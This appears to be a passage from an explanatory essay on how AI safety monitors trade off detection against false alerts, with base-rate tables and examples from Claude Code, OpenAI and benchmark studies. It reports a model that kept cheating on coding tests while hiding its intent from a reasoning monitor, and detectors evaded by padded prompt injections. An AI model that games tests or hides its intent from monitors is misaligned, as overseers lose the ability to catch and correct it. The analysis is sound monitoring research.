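The table gives no PPV in testing for the last four monitors because their developers measured H and F on separate sets of cases. The table can't be used to rank the monitors because some check whole sessions while others check single prompts or actions, and the attacks differ in difficulty. For example, a monitor with an F of 0.004 per action could raise a false alert in a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions.

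### A base rate nobody knows

Developers of AI monitors often have to guess their base rates, whereas aviation can estimate its own from decades of accident records and radar data. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%. That figure is for malicious requests from users, and the researchers acknowledge that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. They require an H of at least 0.75 and a PPV of at least 70%, and none of the monitors they tested met both requirements. A monitor that just met both would have an F of about 2.8%. With the same H and F, its PPV would be about 0.3% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

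The PPV of the monitor in the ten-million example could be almost anything, depending on the base rate:

| Harmful sessions | PPV after first stage | PPV after second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 99% |

The base rate may also change with each new model. A more capable model may attract different users, and an agent that takes more initiative may exceed its instructions more often.

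The number of alerts is a poor guide to changes in the number of harmful sessions. If harmful sessions doubled from 10 to 20 a day, the first stage would give about 9.5 more alerts on top of 10,000, but that total varies by about 100 from day to day by chance. Detecting the increase would take more than a year of steady traffic, by which time the developer would probably have released another model. After the second stage, the daily total would rise from about 109 to 117, an increase that could be detected within a week. Reviewers who examined these alerts could count the true ones directly.

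F also changes with the traffic, so a threshold that works in one place may be wrong in another, as with the sepsis scores. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat, another public collection of conversations. Abbasi and colleagues found much larger changes when a simple detector was applied to agents working in an unfamiliar field with unfamiliar tools. Its F rose from 12–32% to 50–72%.

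### Adaptation and uncertain labels

The people and models that a monitor watches can adapt to it, as network intruders can. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in simulated attacks, one detector's H fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent.

Training can also teach a model to evade its monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a language model that reads another model's written reasoning and detects cheating, such as subverting the tests in a coding task. When developers penalized the suspicious reasoning during training, most of the misbehavior continued, but the reasoning no longer revealed the intent. Alerts would become rarer, so a developer who counted them could wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

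Anthropic tried to limit both kinds of adaptation in Claude Code. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent reads, where an attacker could plant instructions.

The labels used to measure H and F are uncertain too. Whether deleting a set of files is dangerous may depend on what the user meant by "clean up". In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's refusals on requests that users had approved. Users may approve dangerous actions without noticing the danger, so some of these "false" refusals may have been right.

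Labelling errors also limit how small a value of F testers can measure. If reviewers wrongly called one harmless session in 1,000 harmful, ten million sessions would include about 10,000 wrongly labelled ones and ten that were really harmful. A perfect monitor tested against those labels would appear to miss nearly every session labelled harmful.

### For and against tolerating a low PPV

One argument for accepting a low PPV is that a false alert may do very little harm when the response is automatic. If Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 50 false blocks for each dangerous action stopped, and most would require only one retry. Those retries are worthwhile if the dangerous action would have deleted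 a company's database.

Human review is often worse than an imperfect monitor. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers reviewed a series of permission requests, one of which showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles the cry-wolf effect. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

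The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product. But more careful testers could do several times better and still catch less than the classifier.

Opponents can reply that many responses to an alert are more burdensome. A classifier that refuses a chemist's question may leave the chemist with no other way to get an answer. If each false alert suspended an account for a day, users in the ten-million example would lose about 1,050 days of access for each harmful session the monitor caught. If people reviewed the alerts, they would also have to read many harmless private conversations.

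False alerts affect some users more than others. Harmless cybersecurity questions set off the Gemini probe nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests did. A security professional who asked 50 such questions a day would set off about three false alerts. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their trained classifiers did.

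Users may also avoid a monitor that interrupts them too often. OpenAI argued that people bypass slow or noisy safeguards, and it accepted a modestly lower H for its automatic code reviewer to reduce false alerts. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent approval requests lead some users to turn off the sandbox or write rules that allow every command beginning with "python". According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. This evidence is about manual approvals, but false alerts could have a similar effect. If they led users to switch off an automatic monitor in a quarter of sessions, its H across all sessions would fall from 0.83 to about 0.62. A stricter threshold with an H of 0.70 would then catch more, provided users left the monitor on.

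Many true alerts may also prevent little harm, which makes a low PPV harder to justify. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that every monitor tested caught harmful requests more often when the model refused them than when it answered them. Suppose a model refuses eight of ten harmful requests, and a monitor flags those eight and one of the other two. The monitor's H is 0.9, but it prevents only one harmful answer.

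The right minimum PPV therefore depends on what the alert triggers. In the ten-million example, a PPV of 0.1% justifies an automatic second check that costs a fraction of a cent. After that check, the PPV is 8%, which probably justifies nine hours of a reviewer's time. But if the service suspended accounts at that point without a review, about 100 of the 109 people it suspended each day would have done nothing wrong.
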